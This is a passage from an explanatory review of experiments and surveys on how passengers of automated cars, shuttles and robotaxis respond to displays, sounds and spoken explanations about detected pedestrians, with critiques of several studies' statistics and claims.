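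This reading is plausible, but the predictions came from research software that used a single camera, whereas a robotaxi has many cameras and lidar. Viewers were right to think less of the software they saw, but a robotaxi would not necessarily deserve the same judgment. The fall in trust when the planned path was shown is even harder to interpret, because the path was drawn by hand and was not a real plan.

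The design of the 2022 experiment may also explain why it found less reassurance than the headset experiment. People who try five versions in a row notice when the circles disappear, and can probably guess that the researchers hope they will prefer having the circles. In the 2022 experiment, viewers without a display had no other version to compare with theirs. Those who saw no coloured objects wanted more information about what the car had detected (5.3 out of 7, against 4.3 among those who saw them), but they did not trust the car less. Most first-time robotaxi riders also have no comparison, because they see only the display that the company has chosen.

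### Uncertainty and the planned path

A car's predictions become less certain the further ahead they extend. Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) tested ways to draw this uncertainty in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*. In their first experiment, 280 people each watched one two-minute simulated drive. Twelve versions showed the predicted paths of the car and other vehicles as a line, a double line or a widening cone. Some paths changed from blue to red as certainty fell, some faded out, and some did both. A thirteenth version showed no paths.

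Trust, perceived safety and workload did not differ significantly between any version and having no paths. With only about 21 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Fading made the display harder to understand, and one viewer thought the double lines could be mistaken for headlights. The researchers chose a coloured line for their next experiment, partly because earlier research had used one. They claim in their abstract that colour conveys uncertainty best, but these results don't justify so strong a claim.

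The second experiment used real footage, real prediction and planning software, and 238 viewers. This time, showing the car's own planned path increased trust, and showing the predicted paths of other vehicles increased perceived safety. The first of these results is the opposite of what the 2022 experiment found. One likely reason is that the 2023 path came from software that planned how the car would drive, while the earlier one was a row of arrows added in a video editor. (A later paper by the same group cites the 2022 experiment as showing that the planned path increased trust, which is a mistake.)

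The effect of predictions on workload probably depends on what they show. In 2022, workload rose when viewers saw both circles over pedestrians and arrows for other vehicles. In the first 2023 experiment, showing paths only for vehicles left workload between 3.1 and 3.9 on the same 20-point scale, not significantly different from the version without paths. The circles may have caused the extra workload in 2022, since a busy pavement has many more pedestrians than the road has cars. But the 2022 video also showed a real city centre, which may have been more demanding to watch than a simulated one.

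Showing uncertainty can raise or lower trust. *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work, including one experiment in which a simple human-like symbol at the system's limits increased trust and two in which bars or percentages reduced it. A percentage is particularly hard for a rider to use, because a 70% chance that someone will cross doesn't tell the rider whether the car will slow down.

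The form of a display may matter less when something is clearly going wrong. In *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?*, Colley, Krauß and colleagues (2021) had 20 people in virtual reality compare four displays against having none. The displays used augmented reality, a smaller head-up display or bands of light. All four increased trust and perceived safety, with hardly any significant differences between them. Perhaps a critical situation has one obvious hazard, so people can tell what the warning is about even if the symbol isn't in exactly the right place.

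### Three days with the same display

A display that reassures robotaxi passengers on the first day could annoy them or go unnoticed once they have seen it hundreds of times. Jansen and colleagues had 50 people watch six eight-minute drives through Ulm over three days, one each morning and evening. Real software coloured in vehicles, people and signs, and placed symbols above pedestrians to show whether they were likely to cross.

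Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.78 on the second and 3.92 on the third. Perceived safety rose from 0.94 to 1.60 on a scale from −3 to +3, while workload stayed about the same. Trust was only 0.04 points higher in the evening than in the morning.

Nobody watched the drives without the display, so it may not have caused these increases. Six journeys without an accident could have increased trust on their own. Everyone also saw the videos in the same order, so the increases might have occurred because the software made fewer visible mistakes on the third day.

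Of the 25 participants who wrote comments, ten described wrong or unstable symbols that undermined their trust. The display marked a statue as a person and missed people at a bus stop. Some symbols changed so quickly that viewers couldn't tell what the software predicted the pedestrian would do. Nine people complained about too many colours or flashes, and one reported headaches. Participants ranked the colouring of vehicles highest among the parts of the display, and some wanted to remove the pedestrian symbols.

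Average trust therefore rose even though the display visibly made mistakes. Perhaps the smooth driving mattered more to participants than the mistakes, or they learned to ignore the symbols. If they ignored the symbols, their higher trust would not mean that they understood the car better.

The results for fixed displays were less encouraging in the 2026 experiment, in which an algorithm adjusted the display to viewers' ratings. Colley and colleagues gave 74 people either no display or one of five starting designs, including an average of eight experts' choices and a design that participants made themselves. After the first day, the algorithm kept adjusting the display for some participants and left it unchanged for the rest.

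With the unchanged displays, perceived safety was almost the same on all three days, and people found the displays less useful and less attractive over time. With the displays that kept adapting, mental workload fell from 7.3 to 4.9 out of 20 on the second day and to 4.4 on the third, while perceived safety rose from 1.4 to 2.0 and then to 2.2. Most of the improvement in both came by the second day, and the researchers think novelty and familiarity may partly explain this. Trust rose more steadily, by about 0.2 points a day.

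The two groups differed significantly in overall trust, but not in how trust changed from day to day. People in the adapting group were also asked for ratings by a system that responded to them. In a subgroup of about 15 people, those with adapting displays felt much more strongly that the design was their own (6.0 out of 7, against 3.8), so they may have been rating something they felt they had helped to make.

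Practice may explain why trust rose with a fixed display in the 2025 experiment, while an unchanged display brought no such gains in perceived safety in the 2026 experiment. Many participants in the later experiment had already watched a 33-second drive 10 or 15 times on the first day while the algorithm tried out designs, so much of the familiarisation happened before the first full rating. In the earlier experiment, it happened during the three days.

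Neither experiment shows that the benefit of having a display lasts. The first had no group without a display. The second had such a group, but the researchers left it out of their pairwise comparisons over the three days. Three days is also short compared with months of commuting.

### Riders who cannot see the screen

A blind rider can't see a symbol on the windscreen, the pedestrian, or anything else on the street that would explain why the car is slowing. In *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026) tested sounds and speech on 35 people, 12 of whom had visual impairments. Unlike the viewers in the missing-symbol experiment, these participants took the role of riders in a car without a steering wheel.

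Each participant experienced three versions of the same six-minute drive. The low-information version was meant to contain only safety-related sounds. The medium version added information about manoeuvres and the route, and the high version added sights along the way and a description of the destination. Average trust was 3.10 out of 5 with low information, 3.97 with medium and 3.94 with high. The pattern did not differ significantly between sighted and visually impaired participants, although a group of 12 is too small to rule out a difference.

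The increase from low to medium can't be attributed to pedestrian information alone, because the medium version added not only a sound for sudden stops for pedestrians but also spoken route updates and sounds for crosswalks and traffic lights. Visually impaired participants rated the usefulness of pedestrian information 4.3 out of 5, and sighted participants rated it 4.5.

One sighted participant said that such sounds made them more anxious, because if they saw a pedestrian and didn't hear a sound promptly, they might worry that the car had missed the person. A missing symbol causes the same problem, but only riders who can see the pedestrian will notice a missing sound. Blind riders avoid this worry, but they also can't tell when the car really has missed someone. For sighted riders, noticing an error can at least correct excessive trust.

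Blind riders may also be more used to trusting others when they travel. In interviews for *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), blind and low-vision people said they relied on taxi drivers, support workers and strangers in everyday life. "We hand over trust to somebody else every day," one said. This made a driverless car seem less foreign to some, but their trust had limits, and one participant said it would have to build up with experience.

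### Reassurance, harmless errors and unearned trust

Showing riders which pedestrians the car has detected saves them from having to guess. In the headset experiment, participants underestimated the car's detection range by about 11 metres when they had no display. If the car detects pedestrians better than riders think, showing its detections can bring their trust closer to the level its performance justifies.

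But the same circles would have looked just as convincing if the car had been bad at stopping. In the Tempe crash, the test car detected something in the road more than four seconds before it recognised the coming collision. A rider who saw that object on a screen might have assumed the car was about to brake. Trust based on detection alone is misplaced if the car then fails to act. Showing that the car plans to stop would address this more directly, and some participants in the three-day experiment by Jansen and colleagues asked for information about braking and the car's path.

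The opposite problem is a display that makes a safe car look unsafe. The more often a display leaves out pedestrians the car has detected, the less a missing symbol should worry a rider. Suppose a car fails to detect one pedestrian in 10,000, and the display never marks a pedestrian the car has missed. If the display also leaves out one in 20 of the pedestrians the car has detected, the chance that a missing symbol means the car has missed someone is about 1 in 500. If it leaves out only one in 1,000, the chance is about 1 in 11.

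A display that often fails causes a lot of needless worry, and a missing symbol is only weak evidence that the car hasn't detected a pedestrian. A more reliable display would cause fewer false alarms and give riders better reason to take a missing symbol seriously. This is a strong argument for fixing flickering symbols before adding more information.

Designers could also reduce visible errors by showing less information. One participant in the three-day experiment suggested highlighting every detected pedestrian but adding a symbol only for those actually crossing. This would remove many of the changing predictions that people disliked. It would also hide some of the software's uncertainty, and Jansen and colleagues argue that people's preference for a calmer display does not justify leaving that information out.

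Their argument is more convincing for drivers than for riders, because a driver warned of uncertainty can prepare to brake. In their work on visual impairments, Colley and colleagues rejected uncertainty displays because disabled passengers would not be able to take over, but neither would any other rider in a robotaxi. During an encounter that lasts a few seconds, a rider who learns that the software is unsure can do little except worry. The information could still help riders decide whether to wear a seat belt or ride again, but they don't need it displayed above a pedestrian's head to make either decision.

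## Experiments on explaining why the car stopped

A symbol above a pedestrian shows that the car has detected someone. A message such as "stopping because a pedestrian is crossing" also gives the pedestrian as the reason for braking. The voice at Alcalá announced only "pedestrian detected", so riders had to infer the reason themselves. This is easy when one person is standing at an otherwise empty crossing, but harder on a crowded street or when a parked van hides the pedestrian.

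A designer who wants the car to explain its stops has several decisions to make:

| Decision | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Content | What the car is doing ("stopping") | Why it is doing it ("because a pedestrian is crossing") |
| Timing | Before the car brakes | After it has stopped |
| Detail | Vague ("a road user") | Specific ("a pedestrian") |
| Form | Voice | Text |
| Frequency | At every manoeuvre | Only when the risk is high |

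### What riders ask about

In *TimelyTale*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) let riders decide when they wanted an explanation. The 29 participants rode along a 14.8-kilometre route of city streets and faster roads, and could read, snack or use their phones. A mirrored partition hid a human driver, who they believed took control only before and after the route. Whenever they wanted an explanation, they said "now" and told an experimenter what they wanted to know.

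Riders asked about the car's actions an average of 4.5 times in about half an hour, although two never asked and one asked 19 times. Stopping (30%) and slowing down (23%) made up more than half of the actions they asked about. Riders wanted to know what the car was doing, and in about half of their requests they also wanted to know why.

Riders often wanted a reason when the car slowed or stopped, but usually not when it turned or changed lanes. This makes sense, because riders can feel the car brake without knowing why.

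The researchers sorted the requests using 21 labels, including "traffic light" and "school zone" but not "pedestrian". Their results therefore show that riders want stops explained, but not how often they want an explanation when the car yields to a pedestrian. Most of the crossings on the route were at traffic lights, so the car may rarely have had to yield without a red light. Riders may also not need to ask why the car stopped when they can see the pedestrian.

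In *Explainable Automation* (2020), Wintersberger and colleagues showed 56 people videos from inside an automated car. Participants rated their trust in each situation and chose which objects a display should mark. The less they trusted the car, the more feedback they wanted. Low trust may have made them want more information, but difficult scenes could also have both lowered their trust and contained more objects worth marking.

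Hartwich, Hollander and colleagues argue in *Improving Passenger Experience and Trust in Automated Vehicles Through User-Adaptive HMIs* that displays should adapt to the passenger, because more information is not better for everyone.

People also want explanations more in some situations than in others. Colley and colleagues assumed that passengers would want one when a pedestrian crossed unexpectedly. In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues showed people driving videos and asked them when explanations were necessary. Viewers wanted them mainly at critical moments such as near-collisions. Kim and colleagues object that videos may not convey the risk a passenger would feel on the road.

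### Showing what the car sees or giving a reason

*What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier experiment from the same laboratory as *TimelyTale*, tested explanations on the road. It used real vehicles and a mixed-reality display, which adds graphics to the rider's view. *Human-centric Intelligibility for Automated Vehicles* (Kim and Kim, 2025) describes the laboratory's test platform as a Wizard-of-Oz setup, with a hidden human driver.

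The 2023 experiment compared three kinds of visual explanation. One showed what the car perceived, another showed its "attention" (the parts of the scene that mattered most to its decision), and the third showed both. The display was either always on or appeared only in risky situations.

Showing riders what the car perceived, but not why it acted, improved their trust, perceived safety and awareness of the situation without adding mental effort. Kim and Kim later concluded that passengers need to understand what the vehicle is doing rather than why.

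That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The attention display was a heatmap, which is a poor substitute for a reason in words. A bright patch over a pedestrian shows that the person influenced the car's decision, but not whether the car will stop or drive round them. Riders might have responded better to "stopping because a pedestrian is crossing". In *TimelyTale*, about half the requests included a "why" question.

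Research on drivers also suggests that leaving out the reason can cause problems. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* describes an experiment by Koo and colleagues (2015) in which a car braked suddenly to avoid an obstacle. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove worse because they tried to take back control without understanding why it had braked. Hearing both the action and the reason led to the safest driving but took the most mental effort. Passengers can't try to take back control, but an unexplained stop may confuse them just as much.

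### Explaining only when the risk is high

Kim and colleagues concluded that estimated traffic risk could determine when to show an explanation, particularly if riders were overwhelmed with information. The benefit therefore came mainly from removing unnecessary messages. If a display is already simple, switching it off in calm traffic may achieve little.

A display that explains a stop only when risk is high also depends on the car recognising the danger. The test car in Tempe did so only just before impact, so such a display would have stayed blank for most of the approach. It would also stay blank if the car stopped for someone chatting at the kerb who didn't intend to cross, because the risk is low, even though the rider may be very puzzled.

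In *TimelyTale*, Kim and colleagues built a model that predicts when the rider will want an explanation instead of when the traffic is dangerous. Its most useful inputs were the vehicle's movements and the rider's body signals. Such a system could explain an odd stop even if nobody was in danger. But it would often have to detect the braking before it could predict the need, so the explanation would come late.

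Another argument against giving reasons only at risky moments is that they may increase trust less in a frightening stop than in an ordinary one. According to the review in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, Ha and colleagues (2020) found that reasons produced the highest trust when people perceived little risk. A frightened rider may still want to know what happened, though.

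### A pedestrian behind a bus

*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* also reports an online experiment in which 340 people in the United States watched six short simulated drives. In one, the car stopped abruptly, and a few seconds later a pedestrian crossed the road from behind a bus. Each participant saw either no explanation or one of three versions, with or without a voice reading the text. The explanation appeared before the car acted.

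| Version | What it added in the bus scene |
|---|---|
| Perception | "Running pedestrian detected" |
| Comprehension | "Pedestrian has an intention to cross the street" |
| Projection | "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian" |

Each version included the messages above it in the table. Trust was highest with the first two messages together, and significantly higher than with no explanation, the first message alone or all three. However, the results are averages over all six drives, and the other drives involved situations such as an emergency vehicle, a speed limit and merging traffic, so the results do not show how much the messages helped when the pedestrian crossed.

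The researchers suggest that the third message was redundant, because viewers had already worked out the danger. It could also have alarmed them. The projection messages were meant to show what would happen if the car didn't act, but "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian" reads like a forecast. A message saying that the car was going to stop might have raised trust instead of lowering it.

Adding a voice made no significant difference to trust, but it slightly improved viewers' answers to questions about the traffic. It also made them more satisfied with the longest explanation. Viewers who got all three messages as text alone were less satisfied than those who got a shorter text. Perhaps people can take in a long message more easily if they hear it as well as read it, but find the repetition annoying when the message is short.

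The online viewers had nothing else to do, whereas riders in *TimelyTale* spent 42% of their time on their phones. Someone reading a message may miss text on a dashboard but can still hear a voice. The video also paused before the car acted so that viewers could answer three questions about the scene. This gave them more time to think about the explanation than a rider approaching a crossing would have.

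### Before or after the stop

Explaining an action beforehand seems to build more trust than explaining it afterwards. Kim and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found this, by Haspiel and colleagues (2018) and Du and colleagues (2019). But when a car yields to a pedestrian, there may be no time to explain beforehand.

Saying "stopping because a pedestrian is crossing" takes 2.4 seconds at an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers 20 metres in that time. To finish before the car begins a 20-metre stop, the message must start when the car is 40 metres from the stopping point.

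A car that detected so early that it had to stop would do better to use the extra distance to brake than to explain the stop. It could then make the gentle 40-metre stop from the Alcalá trial, which did more for riders' confidence than the displays did.

A voice that starts when the braking starts is more realistic. In the 20-metre stop, it would finish when the car had slowed to 15 km/h and had 5 metres left. In an 8-metre emergency stop, it would finish about half a second after the car had stopped. The car could first say just "pedestrian", which would take only about half a second, and give the full reason once it had stopped.

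An explanation after the event can still be useful. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* cites an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2018) in which drivers took over from the car and then learned why they had been asked to. The explanation improved their understanding, but not their trust. For a rider whose car has braked hard for a child, understanding may matter more than trust, because it could help them decide whether the car behaved well or whether to report a near miss.

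### Vague and specific explanations

Omeiza and colleagues tested the effect of explanations that reveal the car has misidentified something. They recruited 39 people aged 18 to 59, of whom 28 had driving licences and only two had been in an automated vehicle before. Participants sat in a driving seat with a steering wheel and pedals but could not take control. They wore a virtual-reality headset and took three rides of about four to five and a half minutes each.

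During each ride, a voice announced what was on the road and gave reasons for the car's actions. The rides differed in how specific the voice was and how often it was wrong:

- On the vague ride, pedestrians were "road users", every other moving road user was a "vehicle", and a traffic light was a "traffic sign" whatever its colour. These words were too general to reveal a mistake.
- On the mostly accurate ride, the voice named things specifically, and one of its 22 messages was wrong. It called a car a van.
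- On the error-filled ride, 12 of its 24 specific messages were wrong. It called a pedestrian a cyclist, for example, and said that a green traffic light was switched off.

The researchers planted the errors, which never affected the driving. The car obeyed the road rules and avoided collisions on all three rides. After each ride, participants rated their perceived safety, anxiety and urge to take over on scales from 1 to 7. They could also press a button during the ride whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

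| Average | Vague | Specific, mostly accurate | Specific, error-filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1–7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Feeling like taking over (1–7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses per ride | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

Specificity alone had almost no effect on perceived safety or anxiety, but errors had a large effect. On the error-filled ride, people were significantly more anxious than on either of the others, felt significantly less safe than on the mostly accurate one, and pressed the button significantly more often.

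The results for the desire to take over are less clear. This desire was significantly stronger on the error-filled ride than on the vague one, but not significantly stronger than on the mostly accurate one. The researchers report p = 0.017 for the significant difference after correcting for three comparisons, but their published average ranks suggest a corrected value nearer 0.05.

In the abstract of their 2024 preprint on the experiment, Omeiza and colleagues wrote that vague explanations made passengers feel less safe, but the averages of 4.89 and 4.93 do not support this. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, they wrote only that vague explanations did not make passengers feel safer.

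*Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023) describes only the vague and mostly accurate rides, and reports that specific explanations made people want to take over. It probably covers the same experiment as the later papers, because it also had 39 participants and its average ranks for perceived safety are identical. Those ranks (2.15 and 2.22) would be impossible if people had ranked only two rides, since no average could exceed 2.

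### How much of this was about pedestrians?

The paper describes five of the experiment's nine kinds of traffic event, and none of those five involves a pedestrian. In three, another vehicle slows down or gets in the way, and in the other two the car stops at a red light or sets off at a green one.

Pedestrians appeared during the rides. One published image shows a person on a crosswalk, and another comes from the moment the car stopped for a pedestrian and the voice said "stopping because cyclist is crossing my lane". But participants rated each ride as a whole, so their scores also reflect vans, motorbikes and traffic lights.

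One participant wrote that hearing the pedestrian described as a cyclist had made them slightly anxious and likely to want to take over, but that they had still felt safe. The car stopping seems to have mattered more to this participant than the mistake in the description.

Calling a pedestrian a cyclist can still be a serious mistake. Omeiza and colleagues point out that the car has to know the type of road user because different types move differently. A cyclist riding at 5 m/s crosses a 3.5-metre lane in 0.7 seconds, while a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s takes 2.5 seconds. Software that expected a cyclist might predict that the lane would clear 1.8 seconds earlier than it does.

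### The transparency paradox

The "transparency paradox" in the paper's title is that transparency, which should reassure riders, can make them more anxious by exposing harmless mistakes. Omeiza and colleagues suggest that anxiety rises with transparency beyond a certain threshold.

The experiment supports the basic idea but not the threshold. It tested only two error rates, roughly 5% and 50%, so it can't show where anxiety begins to rise or whether it rises suddenly. The two specific rides were equally transparent, so anxiety rose between them because the voice made more mistakes, not because it revealed more about how the car worked.

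Riders also heard each kind of explanation on a different route, so they may have been reacting partly to the traffic or the driving. Five people complained of aggressive manoeuvres on the ride with error-filled explanations, compared with one on the ride with vague explanations. Playing all three sets of messages on the same route, or swapping the routes between participants, would have ruled this out.

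The paradox also looks different if explanations are meant to calibrate trust. Riders should worry about a car that misidentifies half of what it mentions, and the specific messages did make them feel less safe when the software made more mistakes. Vague messages would have sounded the same with either version of the software, so riders could not have used them to tell a good system from a bad one.

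On these rides, the worry was misplaced because the planted errors could not affect the driving. A real car uses its perception software to decide when to brake, so frequent errors there would be better evidence of danger. One participant wrote that they had wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching the car to make sure it was making the right decisions. Having to watch the car spoils the ride, but it is a reasonable reaction when the car can't tell a pedestrian from a cyclist.

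Calibration is less useful to riders than to drivers, however, because riders can't prepare to brake. More information can have drawbacks even for drivers, who preferred it in Wang's *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* although it may have slowed their response to hazards. An operator could report perception errors to its engineers and tell riders only about stops.

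The simulated car also spoke far more often than riders are likely to want. On the mostly accurate ride, it gave 22 messages in just over four minutes, about one every 12 seconds. In *TimelyTale*, riders asked for an explanation about once every seven minutes. Giving fewer messages would reveal fewer harmless errors without making any message vague.

### Reasons that reassure without informing

Even an explanation with hardly any information can be comforting. Omeiza and colleagues cite research by Eiband and colleagues (2019) in which "placebo" explanations, which conveyed nothing helpful, also had positive effects on people. Partly for this reason, Omeiza's team did not include a ride without explanations. They wanted to study how specific an explanation should be, not whether to give one.

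The abstract of the 2023 report says that both kinds of explanation had positive effects on perceived safety and anxiety, but the study did not include a silent ride for comparison. Riders might have felt just as safe if the car had said nothing.

Comments on the vague ride were mixed. Five people described its explanations as reassuring, compared with two on the mostly accurate ride and none on the error-filled one. One participant felt that general words such as "road user" showed a better understanding of the surroundings because they were always correct. But "stopping because of a road user" would be correct for almost any stop in traffic, so its accuracy is little evidence that the car understood its surroundings.

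Six people found the vague explanations unintelligible, and seven complained about their timing, compared with one on each of the other rides. One of them wanted the message to come a few metres before the car stopped, and to say that the traffic light was red instead of mentioning a "traffic sign". A vague message may seem late because the rider has to work out what it refers to.

Even a specific explanation may not give the real reason a car stopped. Omeiza and colleagues' explanations were plausible, but they did not record what had made the simulated car stop. A separate model predicted the car's next action from the surrounding traffic, identified the features that had contributed most to its prediction, and put them into a template consisting of the action, "because", the road user and the location. When the prediction was wrong, a set of rules supplied an explanation instead, and the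 researchers edited the wording and timing by hand.

Language models make this problem more pressing because they can produce a fluent reason for almost any stop. Kim and colleagues note that developers already use them to write driving explanations, but that most research tests whether the explanations are accurate rather than how well they work for passengers. Researchers could test whether riders benefit from the reason itself by comparing a true reason with an irrelevant one and with no explanation. A rider who looks up can see that a pedestrian is crossing, but can't easily tell whether the car stopped because of that pedestrian.

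## What riders of shuttles and robotaxis report

Many participants in the experiments on displays and explanations sat in a laboratory or at their own computer. Riders of shuttles and robotaxis can describe real journeys among ordinary pedestrians. Their reports are less useful for working out causes, because the pedestrians and the braking vary from ride to ride.

### Passenger and pedestrian in one survey

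Surveys about automated vehicles usually ask people either about using one or about encountering one on the road. Bedekar (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, surveyed more than 1,200 pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh, while many earlier surveys asked only about buying or using a vehicle. Hulse, Xie and Galea (2018), in *Perceptions of, and behaviours around, driverless vehicles*, asked the same people about both, as part of GATEway, a trial of driverless pods in Greenwich, London. In 2016, before the pods carried the public, 916 people in the UK rated the risk of various kinds of transport harming them in an accident, from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high).

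| Type of car | Risk as a passenger | Risk as a pedestrian nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 3.18 | 3.20 |
| Human-driven | 2.90 | 3.52 |

People thought automated cars were about equally risky for passengers and pedestrians. But they expected them to be riskier than human-driven cars for passengers and safer for pedestrians. Both differences were statistically significant, though only about 0.3 points. Perhaps people felt that passengers lose a driver they can watch and talk to, while pedestrians no longer have to worry about drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones.

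The difference between men and women was larger than either of these. Women rated the risk of riding in an automated car at 3.54 and men at 2.79, and the gap was similar for walking near one.

The averages are harder to interpret because the middle of the scale, 4, meant "not sure". An average of 3.2 could come from people who all saw a fairly low risk, or from a mix of people who saw almost no risk and people who weren't sure. Such a mix is plausible, since 46% of respondents were uncertain whether they wanted driverless vehicles on public roads.

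The risk to pedestrians seems to have mattered most to the few people who opposed the technology. Each extra point of perceived risk as a pedestrian roughly doubled the odds of having a negative attitude rather than an uncertain one. Perceived risk as a passenger did not significantly predict a negative attitude, but people who thought riding was safe were more likely to have a positive one.

### After a ride in a pod

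In early 2018, the GATEway pods ran along the Thames Path for about a month at up to 15 km/h. Each carried a safety steward and up to three passengers, who sat facing inwards. The 57 passengers who answered a survey gave the pods an average risk rating of 1.65, about half the rating the public gave automated cars in 2016.

Of all 65 people who answered this second survey, including a few pedestrians and a cyclist, 84% were positive about driverless vehicles on public roads, at least under certain conditions, compared with 43% in 2016. But the two surveys had different respondents, and people who choose to ride in a driverless pod probably like the idea already. When Hulse and colleagues asked respondents whether the encounter had changed their minds, 55% said they had been positive before and still were, about 17% had become more positive, and 11% had become less positive. Riding in a pod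 therefore probably changed attitudes much less than the jump from 43% to 84% suggests.

The encounter may also have changed what people worried about. In 2016, respondents who were positive but had reservations mostly wanted thorough safety testing. In the second survey, their main concern was how the vehicles would share space with pedestrians and cyclists. One wrote that driverless cars still had great difficulty predicting what these road users would do.

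The researchers also watched 66 people cross the path near an approaching pod, which gives an idea of what passengers saw. Of these, 32 crossed in front of the pod, 27 crossed behind it and seven waited for it to pass. About half of those who crossed in front did so when the pod was less than 10 metres away. Nobody waved or tried to make contact with the people inside.

The pods in these encounters were slow. At 15 km/h, a vehicle can stop in 10 metres by braking at 0.87 m/s², as gently as the car in Alcalá braked to stop from 30 km/h in 40 metres. A robotaxi travelling at 30 km/h would have to brake four times as hard to stop in 10 metres. Passengers' calm reactions to people stepping in front of a pod are therefore weak evidence of how they would react in a robotaxi.

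### More worried about the people outside

Passengers may feel safe in a shuttle because they can see a steward who could stop it. In *Passenger opinions of the perceived safety and interaction with automated shuttles*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2020) tried to reduce this effect by introducing the steward as someone taking the minutes. The shuttle drove a 1.5-kilometre route around an office campus in Berlin, at an average of 10 km/h, among cars, cyclists and pedestrians. An interviewer talked to 119 people over 62 rides, and passengers filled in a questionnaire afterwards.

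In a doctoral thesis, *User Acceptance of Automated Vehicles in Public Transport*, Nordhoff (2020) reports how worried passengers were about safety, on a scale from 1 (not at all worried) to 6 (extremely worried). They averaged 1.68 for their own safety and 2.57 for the safety of other road users. For their own safety, 89% chose 1 or 2, compared with 54% for other road users. The results for other road users are more relevant to how a vehicle yields, but the title of the U.S. Department of Transportation's summary of the study, *Passenger opinions of interactions with an automated vehicle* (2019), gives only the result for passengers' own safety.

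Passengers can feel safe in a slow shuttle without much trust in its ability to detect people. A collision at the shuttle's top speed, 13 km/h, could seriously injure a pedestrian but would probably not hurt a seated passenger. Researchers who ask riders only about their own safety can therefore miss doubts about whether the shuttle would stop for a pedestrian.

One passenger described a couple walking in front of the shuttle as it slowed. The couple looked the passengers in the eye, as pedestrians do with a driver, but nobody on board could tell them whether the shuttle would stop. "I was nervous for them because they were nervous," the passenger said. A pedestrian's fear can make a rider nervous even if the vehicle is behaving correctly, and none of the experiments on displays dealt with this problem. A message inside the cabin does nothing to calm the pedestrian, but an external display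 might help both of them.

Other passengers were confident that the shuttle would stop. One worried more about arriving late than about the shuttle running someone over. Several said they felt safe because the shuttle was slow or the campus was quiet, and some doubted they would feel the same at 50 km/h in city traffic.

The passengers were also cautious when they imagined being pedestrians. 13% said they would cross in front of the shuttle, while 48% would wait for an acceptable gap, 23% would cross after it had passed and 15% would wait until there was no traffic. In Greenwich, almost half of the people who crossed near a pod actually went in front of it. People may be bolder than they say they would be, or the pods may have seemed less threatening than the shuttle.

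In the Berlin study, no group rode with a visible steward, so the disguise may have made no difference. It may also have failed on some rides, because the steward had to steer the shuttle around obstacles such as parked bicycles. Passengers usually shared the ride and heard each other's answers to the interviewer, which could have influenced what they wrote in the questionnaire.

### A stop button and a bell

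Passengers pressed the emergency button on 28 of the 62 Berlin rides, whereas nobody pressed the one in van Elburg and colleagues' simulator. The Berlin passengers had been told they could use the button, and they said they pressed it to see what would happen, not because they were more frightened. Nordhoff suggests that some may also have distrusted the shuttle or felt responsible for it because nobody seemed to be in charge. Button presses are a poor measure of fear when passengers are allowed to press the button and are curious about what it does.

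The shuttle had a bell to warn people outside, but passengers heard it too and tried to work out what it meant. One took it as a sign that the shuttle had noticed a person and would not run them over. Another asked, "What happened? Is there a kid on the street?" and suggested a message saying that the shuttle had detected an obstacle. A third complained that it kept ringing when grass got in the way.

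The shuttle's bell rings for both grass and children, so passengers can't tell from the sound which one it has detected. Yet one passenger found the reaction to grass reassuring, reasoning that a system this sensitive would respond to anything. That conclusion is risky because a system with frequent false alarms is sensitive to some things but could still miss a person.

Passengers also wanted explanations for stops without an obvious cause. One said the shuttle had stopped without explanation when there was nothing to stop for. Others wanted a screen showing what the shuttle detected, at least until they were used to it. According to the regional innovation agency Innovation Salzburg, passengers in a study of driverless shuttle rides in Austria indicated in 22% of their statements that enough information about the shuttle and its technology would help them feel safe. Some of this information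 would be useful before boarding, when there is more time than during a stop to explain how the vehicle deals with pedestrians.

### Speed and seat direction

In many shuttles, some passengers face backwards. They can't see a pedestrian stepping out ahead, so they feel the braking first and may see the person only once the shuttle has passed. In *Passenger Comfort and Trust on First-time Use of a Shared Autonomous Shuttle*, Paddeu, Parkhurst and Shergold tested how seat direction and speed affected trust. In July 2018, about 55 people rode in pairs around a disused airfield in Bristol in a four-seat automated pod, accompanied by a visible steward and a researcher. Each person took four rides and rated their trust from 0 to 10 after each one.

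| Maximum speed | Facing forwards | Facing backwards |
|---|---|---|
| 8 km/h | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| 16 km/h | 8.3 | 6.7 |

Speed and seat direction both significantly affected trust, and facing backwards mattered much more at the higher speed. Neither significantly affected comfort, although passengers who trusted the vehicle more tended to be more comfortable overall.

The figure of 6.7 is doubtful, however. The paper also gives average trust by ride order, which was 8.2 for the first ride and about 8.5 for each of the other three. These are the same ratings grouped differently, so both sets should have nearly the same overall average, but they average 8.4 by order and 8.1 by speed and direction. An earlier conference version, Paddeu, Parkhurst and colleagues (2018), has the same problem, and its tables include the numbers of people, which rule out a few missing answers as the explanation.

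The rating for riding backwards at 16 km/h is the one most likely to be wrong. In the conference version, its standard deviation is 3.4, about twice that of any other combination. Perhaps the analysis counted some missing answers as zeros. If all the other averages are right, this one should be about 8.0. Facing backwards at the higher speed would then have lowered trust by about 0.4 points instead of 1.6.

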